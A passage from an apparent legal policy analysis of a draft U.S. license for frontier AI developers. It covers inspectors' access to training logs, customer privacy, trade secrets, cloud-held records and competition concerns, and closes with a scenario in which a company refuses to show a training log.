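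The draft leaves out research papers because a ban on publishing them would face a much stricter test. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the government could not stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

The access clauses are easier to defend than a power to refuse licenses, because showing a log to an inspector does not prevent a company from publishing. McMahon also rejected Wheely's claim that reporting trips was compelled speech.

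### Customers' data in the logs

A company's logs may contain private conversations written by people who never applied for a license. Hans (2018) argues in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that courts designed the rules on administrative searches for buildings and business records, not for detailed data about customers. In 2014 New York released taxi records after trying to remove identifying details. A computer scientist undid the anonymization, and a graduate student then traced celebrities' trips.

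Customers' own rights are also growing. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that people can expect privacy in data about their movements, even over a short period (Crocker and Lynch, 2026, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*). A court could extend that reasoning to conversations with a chatbot.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with delivery apps against a New York City law requiring them to give restaurants the names and contact details of customers. The court found the law too broad because it presumed that every customer agreed to the sharing, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the firm that represented DoorDash. Confidential inspection by a regulator differs from giving data to another business, and clause 3 avoids most of the remaining legal risk by requiring a warrant for conversations that identify a customer.

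### Trade secrets and model weights

A developer could object that one careless or dishonest inspector might leak its training methods to a rival or its weights to a foreign government. Clause 6 makes leaks harder by keeping sensitive records on site. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. *Certified Safe*, Salvador's 2024 proposal for approving models, also recommends that a regulator set up its own information and personnel security. None of this removes the risk, but the company already has to trust employees with the same access.

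Because of *Monsanto*, the confidentiality terms must be in force before the first inspection.

The company could also argue that the inspector's daily presence is a taking of its property. In *Cedar Point*, Justice Breyer's dissent warned that the ruling might threaten ordinary inspections of food and preschools, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. The majority replied that the government may require access as a condition of a permit.

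A company that was operating before the license existed might argue that the license gives it nothing new. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, notes that the exception also covers access needed to avoid a risk to the public, which would fit frontier AI better. Business groups may find the broader objection awkward to make, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Cedar Point* (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief*) that admitting inspectors is "frequently a reasonable condition" of a government license.

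### Records in the cloud or abroad

If a developer rents its computers, a cloud company may hold the logs, and the government might try to get them from that company directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not expect privacy in records held by the bank. But the Court limited that idea in a 2018 case about cell phone locations, and the federal Stored Communications Act may forbid a cloud company from handing over a customer's files without legal process or the customer's consent. Clause 7 is safer because it requires the developer to arrange access in its own contracts.

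The license cannot authorize US inspectors to enter a data center in another country. That country's government would have to agree, or the company would have to make the logs available in the United States. If neither happened, the limit on larger runs would apply, and the agency could deny a license to a new applicant. The draft also gives the agency little power over a foreign company that posts its model weights online and does no business in the United States.

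### Whether the license protects incumbents

Licensing can shut out competitors, as it did when the Civil Aeronautics Board approved none of 79 would-be airlines. Large AI companies could support a license for that reason.

The draft reduces the risk by applying only to companies that have spent $10 billion, for which two inspectors would be a small expense. It also sets no limit on the number of licenses. The agency should have to approve any applicant that meets the safety standards, without asking whether the market needs another developer. Only Congress should be able to lower the spending threshold, since established companies might lobby the agency to extend the license requirement to smaller rivals.

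A new company that sued over unfair competition would probably lose. Courts usually uphold economic rules that have any rational purpose, and Mark and Scher consider an equal protection challenge unlikely to succeed. In one exception, a federal appeals court in 2013 let a group of Louisiana monks sell caskets because the state's ban did nothing except protect funeral homes. Rules that are clearly about safety would not have that problem, but unfair competition would still be a good political argument against adding requirements that only large companies can meet.

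### A refused training log

Suppose an AI developer with $50 billion in annual revenue starts a training run on Saturday. On Monday a manager refuses to show anyone the log because it would reveal a new training method.

| Time | Under the draft license | Under an access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The resident inspector gives the company written notice of the refusal. | The outside assessor complains to an executive. |
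| Monday, 1 p.m. | The company has not filed a sealed copy of the log, so it can no longer avoid a fine. | The company's lawyers check whether the agreement covers the log. |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The company must pause the run. It saves the partly trained model. | The run continues. |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | The company files a sealed copy and may resume the run. | The run continues. |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | The hearing officer rules that the inspector may read the log on a company screen but may not copy the training method. The inspector reads it. | The company offers a summary that leaves out the method. |
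| The next Monday | The inspector reads the latest log as usual. | The assessor can accept the summary or publicly report the refusal, if the agreement allows it. |
| Day 30 | If the company had kept refusing, the agency could begin revoking its license. | The assessor can sue or leave, and the company may be able to end the agreement. |

Under the license, the company loses six hours of training for its refusal and faces a fine of up to nearly $7 million for each day. It could have avoided both by filing the sealed copy on Monday morning.

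The pause is a legal duty, and the inspector has no means of shutting off the computers. If the company kept training, the agency would have to ask a federal court for an order. Its case would be simple, because it would need to prove only that the company refused the inspector and continued the run, not that the model was dangerous.

The company might object that it had to stop before anyone heard its side. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a horse trainer's license before a hearing, after one of his horses failed a drug test. It still ruled for the trainer because the state did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. The two-day deadline in clause 8 addresses that problem.

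Under the agreement, the assessor may have a good legal claim but no quick remedy. A court usually awards damages for a broken contract, and a nonprofit that could not read a log has lost little money. It could ask a judge to order access instead, but judges grant such orders at their discretion, and the run might finish first. A stronger contract could set a fixed payment for each day of refusal, provide for fast arbitration, and require a long notice period before the company can end the assessor's access. But the company would have to agree to those terms, and could decline to renew them.
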